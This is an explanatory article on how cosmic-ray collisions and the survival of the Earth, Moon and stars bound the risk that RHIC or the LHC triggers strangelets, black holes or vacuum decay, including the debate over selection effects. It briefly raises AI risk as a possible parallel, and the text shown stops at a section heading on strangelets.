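# Cosmic-ray and astrophysical evidence against collider catastrophes, and whether AI risk has an equivalent

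## The machines, the fears and the idea of checking them against cosmic rays

A particle collider accelerates two beams of protons or atomic nuclei to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on so that physicists can study what comes out. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up on Long Island in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions could trigger a process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied with theoretical arguments and with evidence from cosmic rays, which are protons and atomic nuclei that travel through space at close to the speed of light. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, sometimes in more violent collisions than any laboratory has produced. Some people now have similarly grave fears about advanced artificial intelligence,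 but it is much less clear whether there is any comparable natural evidence about that risk.

A natural experiment is a set of past natural events similar enough to a planned experiment to show what the experiment would do. A cosmic-ray bound is an upper limit on the probability of a collider catastrophe, inferred from the harmless outcome of cosmic-ray collisions.

### What the machines collide

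RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was the first collider designed for heavy ions (the bare nuclei of heavy atoms). It is best known for colliding gold nuclei. Each gold nucleus contains 197 protons and neutrons, collectively called nucleons. RHIC accelerated each nucleon to an energy of 100 GeV (100 billion electronvolts), roughly a hundred times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Two colliding nuclei therefore had a combined energy of about 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts).

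The LHC belongs to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and runs in a 27-kilometre ring. It was designed to accelerate protons to 7 TeV in each beam, giving 14 TeV per collision, and lead nuclei to about 2.8 TeV per nucleon. It has come close to the design energy for protons, and *Evidence for the decay $B^0 \to μ^+ μ^-$* (Zuo, 2026) reports proton collisions at 13.6 TeV in 2024 and 2025.

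RHIC's gold collisions have a total energy of 40 TeV, compared with 14 TeV for the LHC's proton collisions, but the gold figure is spread over nearly 400 nucleons. Total energy is also a poor guide to danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if it were a good one, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any accelerator experiment. New phenomena need energy packed into a tiny volume, and the LHC's proton collisions concentrate energy well beyond what RHIC can do. RHIC was new in the number of quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, that it made collide at high energy at the same moment.

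Neither machine is running in late 2026. RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) describes the dismantling of one of its two rings to make way for a new Electron-Ion Collider. The LHC's last collisions for physics came on 14 June. CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* reports that since 2010 there have been 54 million billion proton collisions ($5.4 \times 10^{16}$) in each of the detectors ATLAS and CMS, plus about 300 billion heavy-ion collisions. CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun* reports that crews have been removing the magnets on either side of those two detectors since 7 September. The question of safety still matters because CERN plans to restart the machine in 2030 as the High-Luminosity LHC, with up to ten times the collision rate of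 the original design.

### Three ways to lose a planet

The strangelet fear concerns collisions of heavy nuclei. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter made of roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks, and since the 1980s some theorists have thought that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with positive charge would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, turn negative again by capturing electrons, and attract the next. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how the lump would sink to the Earth's centre and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius. This could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, even very small lumps last long enough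 to matter, a collision can make one, and its preferred charge is negative. Jaffe and colleagues report that specialists think each of these four conditions is unlikely.

The main worry about the LHC's proton collisions became microscopic black holes, which are hypothetical black holes far smaller than an atom. Under Einstein's general relativity, gravity between particles is much too weak for the LHC to make one. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, and in a few of them gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances that the LHC might make one. Even then, theorists expect the hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, the predicted emission of particles by black holes. Nobody has observed that radiation directly. The fear is that a hole would fail to evaporate, settle inside the Earth and swallow it.

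Vacuum decay would spread destruction the furthest, well beyond the Earth. Physicists regard empty space as a medium that can exist in more than one state, much as water can be liquid or ice. Its present state may be metastable, meaning that it can last for some time but could eventually decay to a state of lower energy. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory strongly suggested that RHIC was too weak to create such a bubble, but they admitted that theory alone could hardly give an unequivocal limit.

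### From a letters page to two CERN panels

Piet Hut and Martin Rees checked the vacuum question against cosmic-ray data in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal. The public heard about collider disasters sixteen years later. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the alarm to the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, which printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who was worried that RHIC might make black holes. The theorist Frank Wilczek, later a Nobel laureate, replied that it would not. He then volunteered that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", while calling an actual disaster "not plausible". He also compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, and Dar and colleagues suspected that this comparison did the damage. (Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, has Wagner fearing strangelets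 from the start. Johnson cites the letter by its printed heading, "Black Holes at Brookhaven", and is probably right.)

Later that month, John Marburger, then Brookhaven's director, asked the physicists Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek for a report. Their review, dated 28 September 1999, found no reason to delay RHIC. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three theorists at CERN, independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time, using the cosmic-ray data differently. RHIC collided its first gold nuclei the following year.

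The LHC reopened the question. In 2002 the string theorist Steven Giddings pointed out that extra dimensions might undercut the Brookhaven committee's reasoning about black holes. Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general, set up an LHC Safety Study Group, which reported in 2003 that the machine might make black holes but that they would evaporate before doing harm. Some physicists later doubted that they would evaporate, so in 2007 CERN convened a second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG). Its report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), also considered what would happen if the black holes were stable. It relied on a long analysis by Giddings and panel member Michelangelo Mangano of what stable black holes would do to stars. Opponents sued unsuccessfully, and critics questioned the reviewers' independence.

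### Converting a cosmic ray into a collider

Cosmic rays reach energies that no accelerator approaches, but the fair comparison is between centre-of-mass energies, the part of a collision's energy that is available for making new particles. When two equal beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel and all the energy is available. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so the debris has to carry the incoming momentum onward, and most of the energy goes into that forward motion.

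Take a proton of energy $E$ and momentum $p$ that hits a proton at rest, and write $m$ for the proton's mass in energy units. Relativity gives the centre-of-mass energy as

$$E_{\rm cm}^2 = (E+m)^2 - p^2 = 2mE + 2m^2,$$

because $E^2 - p^2 = m^2$. When $E$ is far larger than $m$, the last term hardly matters and

$$E_{\rm cm} \approx \sqrt{2mE}.$$

The proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV and the LHC's design energy is 14,000 GeV, so to match an LHC collision a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of $E \approx 14{,}000^2 / (2 \times 0.94) \approx 10^8$ GeV, or $10^{17}$ electronvolts.

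Because of the square root, matching ten times the collider energy takes a hundred times the cosmic-ray energy. The most energetic cosmic rays on record carry around $10^{20}$ electronvolts, which for a proton means a centre-of-mass energy of about 430 TeV, some thirty times the LHC's. For nuclei, the same formula applies to each nucleon. RHIC's 200 GeV per pair of nucleons corresponds to a cosmic-ray nucleus with about 20 TeV per nucleon, or some $4 \times 10^{15}$ electronvolts for a whole lead nucleus, which is modest for a cosmic ray. The difficulty with heavy ions is that very heavy nuclei make up only a tiny fraction of cosmic rays.

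### Turning survival into a number

Suppose each collision of a certain kind has the same unknown chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and that $N$ such collisions have happened in nature without one. The probability of so clean a record is $(1-p)^N$, or very nearly $e^{-pN}$. If $p$ were as large as $3/N$, that probability would be $e^{-3}$, about 5%. So at 95% confidence $p$ is below $3/N$. Physicists who want only the order of magnitude often write $1/N$. If the collider is going to make $n$ collisions, the chance that any of them ends in disaster is at most about

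$$\frac{3n}{N}.$$

The Earth provides an example. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays with energies of at least $10^{17}$ electronvolts arrive at a rate of about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ per square centimetre per second. Over the planet's whole surface, that is roughly 250,000 every second, or a little more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ over 4.5 billion years. With $N = 3 \times 10^{22}$, the chance of catastrophe per collision is below $10^{-22}$. The panel expected the LHC to make about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so $n = 2 \times 10^{17}$, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole programme is below $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 50,000.

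That figure is an upper limit, and the actual risk could be much lower. But a limit of one in 50,000 is not very reassuring when everyone's life is at stake, so the reviewers considered larger targets. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and the same calculation for it gives an upper limit of two in a billion.

The example also makes the generous assumption that every cosmic ray is a proton. An iron nucleus of $10^{17}$ electronvolts shares that energy among 56 nucleons, each of which hits a proton with a centre-of-mass energy of only about 1.8 TeV, so the true $N$ depends on how many of the arriving cosmic rays are protons. The evidence from Earth's survival is also biased by an observation selection effect, since nobody would be left to count cosmic rays if one had destroyed the Earth. The survival of distant stars is better evidence in this respect, at least for disasters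 that stay local, because people could have watched those stars disappear.

The LHC's own safe record, by contrast, adds very little. It has produced about $10^{17}$ collisions in its two main detectors. For another run of the same length, the formula gives an upper bound of 3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A useful bound needs $N$ to be far larger than $n$, and only natural collisions have been that numerous.

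### Slow products and fast ones

Two collisions with the same centre-of-mass energy can leave their products moving at very different speeds. In a collider the two momenta cancel, so a heavy new object can come out nearly at rest in the laboratory. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary body, the same object keeps moving with the rest of the debris. If it is at rest relative to the centre of mass, it travels at nearly the speed of light, with a Lorentz factor (the ratio of its total energy to its rest energy) of about $\sqrt{E/2m}$. This is about 100 for a collision equivalent to RHIC's and more than 7,000 for one equivalent to the LHC's.

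The speed of the collision products hardly matters for vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light wherever it began, but it matters a good deal for strangelets. Dar and colleagues estimate that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light has a fair chance of surviving its collisions with nuclei and stopping after passing through the equivalent of about a centimetre of water. A strangelet moving at nearly the speed of light would most likely break up at the first nucleus it hit. The Moon might therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays only because every strangelet made there broke up before it could stop, which would not protect the Earth from a slow strangelet made at RHIC.

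Nothing would break up a black hole made by a cosmic ray, but if it were electrically neutral, it could pass straight through the Earth. Some black holes made at the LHC, by contrast, might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

How serious this gap is depends on the case. For strangelets, it applies fully only if collisions make them solely at rest in the centre of mass. Most theorists expected them to form instead among the fragments that keep moving with the original nuclei. In a cosmic-ray impact, one set of those fragments comes from the stationary target and is already slow, so any strangelets among them would be slow too. Jaffe and colleagues therefore thought the lunar evidence was more than adequate and saw no physical reason for the pessimistic assumption. Dar and colleagues did not argue that it was likely either. They adopted it as the worst case because they wanted a limit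 that did not depend on theories of how strangelets form.

Closing the gap by observation requires finding natural collisions whose products end up slow. Two cosmic rays sometimes collide nearly head-on in open space, almost exactly as particles do in a collider. Alternatively, a very dense star might stop even a fast black hole. Both options make $N$ smaller, because head-on collisions between cosmic rays are rare and dense stars are small targets.

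## Vacuum decay and the count of past cosmic-ray collisions

The speed of the collision products hardly matters for vacuum decay, so a cosmic-ray collision is as good a test of it as a collider collision of the same energy. The main weakness of the evidence is that a bubble of decayed vacuum would expand so fast that it would arrive without warning and leave nobody to report it. The fact that people are here to count past collisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

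### How a bubble would have to start

Quantum field theory describes empty space as a set of fields, each resting at a local minimum of its energy, like a ball in a valley. In a metastable vacuum, a deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge, and quantum mechanics allows a small region of space to tunnel through the ridge to reach it.

The Soviet physicist Lev Okun worked out the consequences in 1974 with Igor Kobzarev and Mikhail Voloshin, and Okun (2002), in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, recalls the central step. The inside of a bubble has less energy than the space around it, but the wall between the two costs energy. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference in energy density and $\sigma$ is the wall's energy per unit area, a bubble of radius $R$ at rest has energy

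$$E(R) = 4\pi R^2\sigma - \frac{4\pi}{3}R^3\varepsilon.$$

When $R$ is small, the wall's energy dominates, and the bubble shrinks and vanishes. The total energy $E$ peaks at $R = 2\sigma/\varepsilon$, and any larger bubble keeps growing. A bubble that tunnels out of undisturbed space has no energy to draw on, so it must appear with $E = 0$, at $R = 3\sigma/\varepsilon$. A collision supplies energy, so it would only have to get a bubble over the peak of $16\pi\sigma^3/(3\varepsilon^2)$.

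Okun writes that his back shivered when he first thought of a collider creating such a bubble. He reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. A few months later he told Andrei Sakharov, who said such theoretical work should be forbidden and rejected Okun's argument: "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead."

Theory could not settle the matter, because $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on the shape of the energy landscape, which nobody had measured. By 1999 Jaffe and colleagues were confident that the world was already in the stable vacuum of the strong force, which holds nuclei together. They knew much less about the physics that gives particles their masses, and the LHC did not find the Higgs boson until 2012. A limit calculated from a guessed landscape would have been only as reliable as the guess, so they needed one that did not involve $\sigma$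 or $\varepsilon$.

### Counting collisions in the past light cone

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, got such a limit by counting past cosmic-ray collisions. Our past light cone is the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere inside it would already have reached us. None has, so none of the collisions in that region started one, and the limit depends only on how many there were.

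Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, retrace the calculation for cosmic rays above $10^{20}$ electronvolts. The measured flux implies a density $\rho$ of about $10^{-23}$ per cubic metre, or roughly one such particle in a cube 40,000 kilometres on a side. For the effective target area $a$ that each particle presents, Hut and Rees took the square of its quantum wavelength, about $10^{-52}$ square metres. The number of collisions per cubic metre per second is then $\rho^2 a c \approx 3 \times 10^{-90}$, where $c$ is the speed of light. At that rate a given particle would wait some $10^{59}$ years for a collision. But the past light cone is enormous. Its volume in space and time is about $c^3T^4$, with $T$ equal to ten billion years, so

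$$N \approx \rho^2 a c \times c^3 T^4 \approx 8 \times 10^5.$$

Hut and Rees's final estimate was that $10^5$ past cosmic-ray collisions had reached about $10^8$ TeV, seven million times the LHC's design energy. *Science News* covered the result in April 1983 under the headline *Accelerators Won't Hasten Doomsday*.

Newer data have changed the count in both directions. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina found that the cosmic-ray flux drops steeply above about $3 \times 10^{19}$ electronvolts. Using the observatory's spectrum, Mack and McNees get only a few thousand collisions. The drop probably occurs because the most energetic particles lose energy to the faint microwave radiation that fills space, so they cannot cross cosmological distances. In that case, they are also not spread evenly through the universe, although the calculation assumes they are.

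Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, argues that the unevenness matters far more than the drop. Cosmic rays must be densest near the objects that accelerate them, and the collision rate depends on the square of the density. He estimates that this raises the rate by a factor of a million if the acceleration happens across galaxy-sized regions around giant black holes, and by $10^{38}$ or more if it happens close to magnetars (highly magnetised neutron stars). Nobody has identified the sources, so the true increase is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. However, clumping can only raise the collision rate, because the average of a squared density is never less than the square of the average.

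A few thousand collisions, or even $10^5$, would be useless as evidence about a machine that makes $10^{17}$. The evidence that the LHC is safe comes from the much more numerous collisions at lower energies that still exceed 14 TeV. Ellis and colleagues extend their count from the Sun to the $10^{22}$ or so similar stars in the visible universe, which have together absorbed the equivalent of $10^{31}$ LHC programmes and absorb another $3 \times 10^{13}$ every second. Taken at face value, this puts the chance that the LHC programme triggers vacuum decay below about $3 \times 10^{-31}$. Some of those impacts happened too recently and too far away for a bubble to have reached us, which weakens the limit slightly.

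### Heavy nuclei and the figure for gold

None of this answers Sakharov's point about nuclei. Nobody knew whether hundreds of quarks colliding at once would disturb the vacuum more than a single pair of very energetic protons. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut describes extending the count to heavy nuclei for a conference at Brookhaven in September 1983. He again found no reason to worry, though he thought it worth finding out what the highest-energy cosmic rays are made of.

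Jaffe and colleagues updated his result. For two nuclei of mass number $A$ (the number of nucleons), each with an energy above $E$ per nucleon, they estimate the number of collisions in our past light cone as

$$N \sim 10^{47}\left(\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma({\rm Fe})}\right)^2\left(\frac{56}{A}\right)^{2.7}\left(\frac{100\ {\rm GeV}}{E}\right)^{3.4},$$

where $\Gamma(A)/\Gamma({\rm Fe})$ is the abundance of the nucleus in cosmic rays relative to iron, whose mass number is 56. For iron at RHIC's energy every factor after the first equals 1, so $N$ is $10^{47}$. RHIC's planners expected about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions over ten years. Dividing one by the other gives the review's headline bound of $2 \times 10^{-36}$. (The review uses $n/N$; the 95% limit is three times larger.)

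But RHIC was built to collide gold, which is rare. The review groups all nuclei with more than 70 protons and puts their abundance at $10^{-5}$ of iron's. Because a collision takes two of these nuclei, that factor is squared, and $N$ falls to $10^{37}$. The bound becomes $2 \times 10^{-26}$, the figure the review quotes.

That figure leaves out the mass factor in the review's equation. For gold ($A = 197$), the factor $(56/197)^{2.7}$ is about 0.034. Including it lowers $N$ to $3 \times 10^{35}$ and weakens the bound to about $6 \times 10^{-25}$, thirty times the quoted value.

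It isn't obvious which number is right, because the exponent 2.7 is puzzling. A heavier nucleus is a bigger target, which should raise the count in proportion to $A^{2/3}$. The exponent makes sense if the abundances are for nuclei of equal total energy. A nucleus of mass $A$ then needs $A$ times the energy to have the same energy per nucleon, and since the flux above a given energy falls roughly as $E^{-1.7}$, the count falls by a factor of $A^{1.7}$ for each of the two nuclei. The combined exponent is $2/3 - 3.4$, or about $-2.7$. But elsewhere the review defines its abundances at equal energy per nucleon, where only the target size should matter, and on that reading the bound would be about $9 \times 10^{-27}$. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion on either reading.

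The abundance of gold is a larger uncertainty. When the committee wrote, physicists had measured iron in cosmic rays up to about 2 TeV per nucleon but had no direct measurements of much heavier nuclei above 10 GeV per nucleon. The committee assumed that the proportions stay the same at higher energies. Okun allows for heavy nuclei being only $10^{-10}$ as abundant as iron, which would raise the bound for gold to between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-14}$, still a tiny probability. The same formula gives a rough figure for the LHC's lead collisions, which have 28 times RHIC's energy per nucleon. With an abundance of $10^{-5}$ and the 300 billion heavy-ion collisions that CERN reports, the bound is about $10^{-19}$.

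None of these numbers is the actual probability of disaster, because each holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make this point in *Probing the Improbable*, and think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. The missing mass factor was such a mistake, in a review by four eminent physicists, and it was harmless only because the margin was so wide. For a bound near $10^{-26}$, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the argument is sound.

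### Why survival alone proves little

The most serious doubt about the argument is whether our existence shows that no bubble has formed. Ellis and colleagues argue that it does, because dangerous bubbles would have consumed large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago, and the universe still exists. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, object that this ignores the observation selection effect.

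The ordinary calculation treats the absence of past vacuum decay as evidence that the chance of decay per collision is small. But observers can exist only where decay has not reached them, so they will find none in their past, however large that chance is. If bubbles swept through a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, a few places would escape by luck, and any surviving observers would be there. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that our survival does not seem to rule out this scenario, in which we would soon be destroyed.

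For strangelets and black holes, the survival of other planets and stars partly avoids the problem. Tegmark and Bostrom note that every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years and that astronomers see stars more than ten billion years old. We can't check for vacuum decay this way, because the light from a distant planet's destruction would reach us together with the bubble that destroyed it.

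### What the Earth's late formation adds

Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. If destruction were frequent, most planets that lasted long enough to produce observers would have formed early, before a catastrophe was likely. A planet with observers that formed as late as the Earth did, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, would be a rare exception.

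They start from a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time $t_p$ after the Big Bang, written $f_p(t_p)$. The estimate allows for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for sterilisation by supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They then suppose that regions of space are destroyed at random, once per time $\tau$ on average, so that a region survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$. Observers appear some further time $t_o$ after their planet forms, and the chance that the place survives until then is

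$$e^{-(t_p+t_o)/\tau} = e^{-t_p/\tau}\,e^{-t_o/\tau}.$$

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to appear. Because the expression splits into two factors, however, that unknown drops out, and the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow the distribution

$$f_p^*(t_p) \propto f_p(t_p)\,e^{-t_p/\tau}.$$

A short $\tau$ shifts this distribution towards early dates. If $\tau$ were one billion years, the exponential would be about 60 times larger for a planet formed at 5 billion years than for one formed at 9.1 billion. For each value of $\tau$, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate the probability that an observer's planet would have formed as late as the Earth. They rule out $\tau$ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99%, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They summarise this as at most one sterilising catastrophe per billion years.

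To apply this to colliders, they use the Brookhaven review's figure that natural events would trigger these disasters at least $10^3$ times as often as accelerators would. Dividing a rate of $10^{-9}$ per year by $10^3$ gives a maximum risk from accelerators of $10^{-12}$ per year.

Nearly all of the gap between this bound and the much stronger Brookhaven bounds comes from the very cautious factor of $10^3$. If $\tau$ is at least 2.5 billion years, then on average no more than about 5.5 bubbles can have swept past a given place in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The ordinary calculation, which ignores selection, allows at most 3 at the same confidence. So if Tegmark and Bostrom are right, correcting for the selection effect weakens the collision-count bounds by only a factor of about two.

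Their assumptions matter more than this factor. They treat the rate of destruction as constant, and they expect the planet-formation model to be off by perhaps 20%. Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the rate of destruction by bubbles would rise with time, because the past light cone of any place keeps growing, and that allowing for this strengthens the limit. The unknown delay drops out only if it has the same distribution on early and late planets, an assumption that is less visible in the paper and that nobody can check with only one inhabited planet to go on. The inference also relies on a single date, the Earth's, and assumes that the Earth is a typical inhabited planet.

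Garisto (2020) later criticized that last idea in *How to Select Observers*, showing that selection effects can appear or vanish depending on how the observer is assumed to have been chosen. In one example, a prison has a small block of two cells and a large block of six, and a prisoner learns that he is in cell number 2. If he was equally likely to be put in any of the eight cells, the two blocks are equally probable, since each has one cell with that number. But if someone first picked a block at random and then a cell within it, he had a 1/2 chance of getting cell 2 in the small block and a 1/6 chance in the large one, so the probability that he is in the small block rises to 3/4. Garisto concludes that anyone who invokes or dismisses such effects should first state how the observer was selected.

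The same choice arises for vacuum decay. A universe with a short $\tau$ contains fewer observers than one with a long $\tau$. Some philosophers would weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts, much as the prisoner does when he treats all eight cells alike. Our existence 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang then counts fully against a short $\tau$, with a weight of $e^{-13.7/\tau}$ when $\tau$ is in billions of years, as in the ordinary survival calculation. Garisto rejects that weighting for mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as different values of $\tau$, so his standard favors Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious method. The two methods differ only by a factor of about two, so the conclusion that colliders are safe holds under either.

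### The Higgs vacuum since 2012

Since the discovery of the Higgs boson, physicists have been able to calculate the energy of the Higgs field at field values far beyond any experiment, provided that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, still holds there. The result depends mainly on the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the top quark's influence turns the Higgs field's self-coupling negative near $10^{10}$ GeV. Beyond that point the field has states of lower energy than the present one, so our vacuum is metastable, with a lifetime much longer than the age of the universe.

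The conclusion is uncertain because the top quark's measured mass is close to $171.53 \pm 0.42$ GeV, the limit below which the vacuum would be absolutely stable. One recent analysis gives $172.81 \pm 0.26$ GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit, while a measurement by the CMS experiment gives $170.5 \pm 0.8$ GeV, below it. The most precise direct value is $172.52 \pm 0.33$ GeV, but this is a parameter in the simulation software, and converting it to the mass used in the theory adds an uncertainty of 0.5 to 1 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses $172.4 \pm 0.7$ GeV and finds that stability is still possible. A future electron–positron collider could measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV.

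Even that would not be decisive, because unknown particles could change the landscape at high energies. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6%, but most answers were far from it. Seven respondents gave 70% or more, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, many because they doubt the model at high energies, and six answered 50%, often to mean that they didn't know.

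Metastability would make colliders dangerous only if a collision could start a bubble, and theory is now much more informative about this than it was in 1999. Strumia calculates that a Higgs bubble able to grow must contain around a thousand overlapping Higgs quanta. If the top of the energy barrier lies at $10^{10}$ GeV, the bubble also needs about 500 joules, roughly 200 million times the energy of an LHC collision. The larger obstacle is that two colliding particles would have to turn all of that energy into one smooth lump of a thousand quanta, which has a probability of order $e^{-1000}$. On the most generous assumptions about cosmic-ray sources, Strumia puts the number of natural collisions near the required energy below $e^{160}$.

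So cosmic rays could not have triggered a decay of the Higgs vacuum, and the absence of a decay after their collisions is no evidence that this vacuum is stable. The count of past collisions is still useful evidence against dangers that nobody has calculated, such as an unknown field with a lower barrier, but only for the kinds of collision that have occurred in nature. A machine that focused a thousand energetic Higgs bosons on one point could in principle start a bubble. Strumia describes such a machine as unrealistic, but he finds that cosmic rays have never collided in such numbers at these energies.

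The hot early universe, which first reassured Okun, is not a good substitute either. Strumia notes that heat adds a barrier that helps hold the Higgs field in place. A collision in cold, empty space lacks that protection, so the universe's survival of that early heat is weak evidence that the collision would be safe.

Some of the physicists whom Stone and colleagues surveyed still relied on natural precedent. Asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could induce decay in a metastable vacuum, 11 of the 20 answered 0%, and four of them argued that it would already have happened if it were possible. Five others answered 90% or more, on the grounds that such a civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, which is inconsistent with their published breakdown, because the answers listed there imply an average above 25%. They stress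 that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned machines.

### Black holes as seeds

A collision might also start a bubble indirectly, by creating a microscopic black hole. In a series of papers from 2014 onwards, Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and colleagues argued that a small evaporating black hole can seed vacuum decay, and that the bubble generally forms before the hole has finished evaporating. The usual reason for not worrying about microscopic black holes is that Hawking radiation should make them evaporate, but if they are right, a hole that evaporated could destroy far more than one that survived.

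Mack and McNees used the idea to study extra dimensions. If gravity becomes strong at some energy $E_*$ within the reach of cosmic rays, collisions between cosmic rays should have made tiny black holes throughout the history of the universe. With one extra dimension, they calculate $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ such black holes in our past light cone for $E_* = 10^{18.5}$ electronvolts, and 2.6 million for $10^{18.8}$ electronvolts. If each black hole were likely to seed vacuum decay, we should not be here, so they exclude values of $E_*$ from about $10^{17}$ to $10^{18.8}$ electronvolts for one extra dimension, and up to $10^{18.1}$ for six. Earlier limits from colliders and stars stop at around $10^{15}$ electronvolts.

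This is an inference from survival, and Mack and McNees do not correct it for selection. The correction would hardly matter, since Tegmark and Bostrom's limit allows about five bubbles and the calculation predicts millions. The physical assumptions are much less certain. The vacuum must be metastable, and the Higgs field must become unstable at an energy below $E_*$. The analysis is fully reliable only if the instability sets in at $10^{17}$ or $10^{18}$ electronvolts, but the most likely range is $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$. The seeding mechanism is also disputed. Strumia thinks that black holes trigger decay only at an exponentially slow rate, much as heat does, though he acknowledges that claims in the literature differ.

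Black holes at the LHC fall outside the excluded range, because the LHC could make them only if $E_*$ were around $10^{13}$ electronvolts or less. The argument from the collision count still applies to them, because it does not depend on how a bubble starts. If the LHC can make black holes that seed vacuum decay, cosmic rays have already made them too, in collisions equivalent to about $10^{31}$ LHC programmes.

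## Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Unlike vacuum decay, which is a concern for any powerful collider, strangelets are a concern mainly for machines that collide heavy nuclei, because a strangelet needs dozens of quarks in one place. Past cosmic-ray collisions are also harder to use as evidence about strangelets, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray could have done visible harm only if it slowed down in one piece inside a body whose destruction people would notice. Jaffe and colleagues chose the Moon as that body.

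### Why strange matter might be stable

Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same quantum state. In a lump made only of up and down quarks, the low-energy states fill up and the remaining quarks have to take higher ones. Strange quarks have low-energy states of their own, so converting some of the up and down quarks into strange ones can lower the lump's energy. But a strange quark is much heavier. *Searches for Stable Strangelets in Ordinary Matter* puts its mass at about 150 MeV (million electronvolts), against about 4 MeV for an up or down quark. If the conversion lowers the energy by more than the extra mass adds, strange matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

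Arnold Bodmer published a similar idea in 1971, but according to *NJL-model analysis of dense quark matter*, a 1984 paper by Edward Witten attracted wide attention. Witten was trying to explain dark matter.

Ordinary nuclei could exist even if strange matter were more stable. To become a strangelet, an iron nucleus, which has 56 nucleons, would have to convert roughly 56 of its quarks into strange quarks. The first few conversions would raise its energy, so nearly all of them would have to happen at once. According to *Searches for Stable Strangelets in Ordinary Matter*, this should take far longer than double beta decay, a rare form of radioactivity with typical lifetimes of around $10^{20}$ years.

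Nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether strange matter is stable. In 1984 Edward Farhi and Robert Jaffe, who later worked on the Brookhaven review, used a simplified model in which quarks move freely inside a "bag" and each unit of the bag's volume adds a fixed amount of energy. The most stable nuclei have about 930 MeV of energy per baryon, meaning per three quarks, as *Strangelets* (2019) explains. Strange matter would need less than that to be absolutely stable. Farhi and Jaffe found a range of parameters for which it does have less, but the bag's energy per unit volume has to be lower than the values physicists usually favor. The question is still open, and *Abnormal dense and dilute nuclear systems* (2025) describes some models in which strange matter is stable, some in which it is only metastable, and some in which it is unstable.

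### What would make a strangelet dangerous

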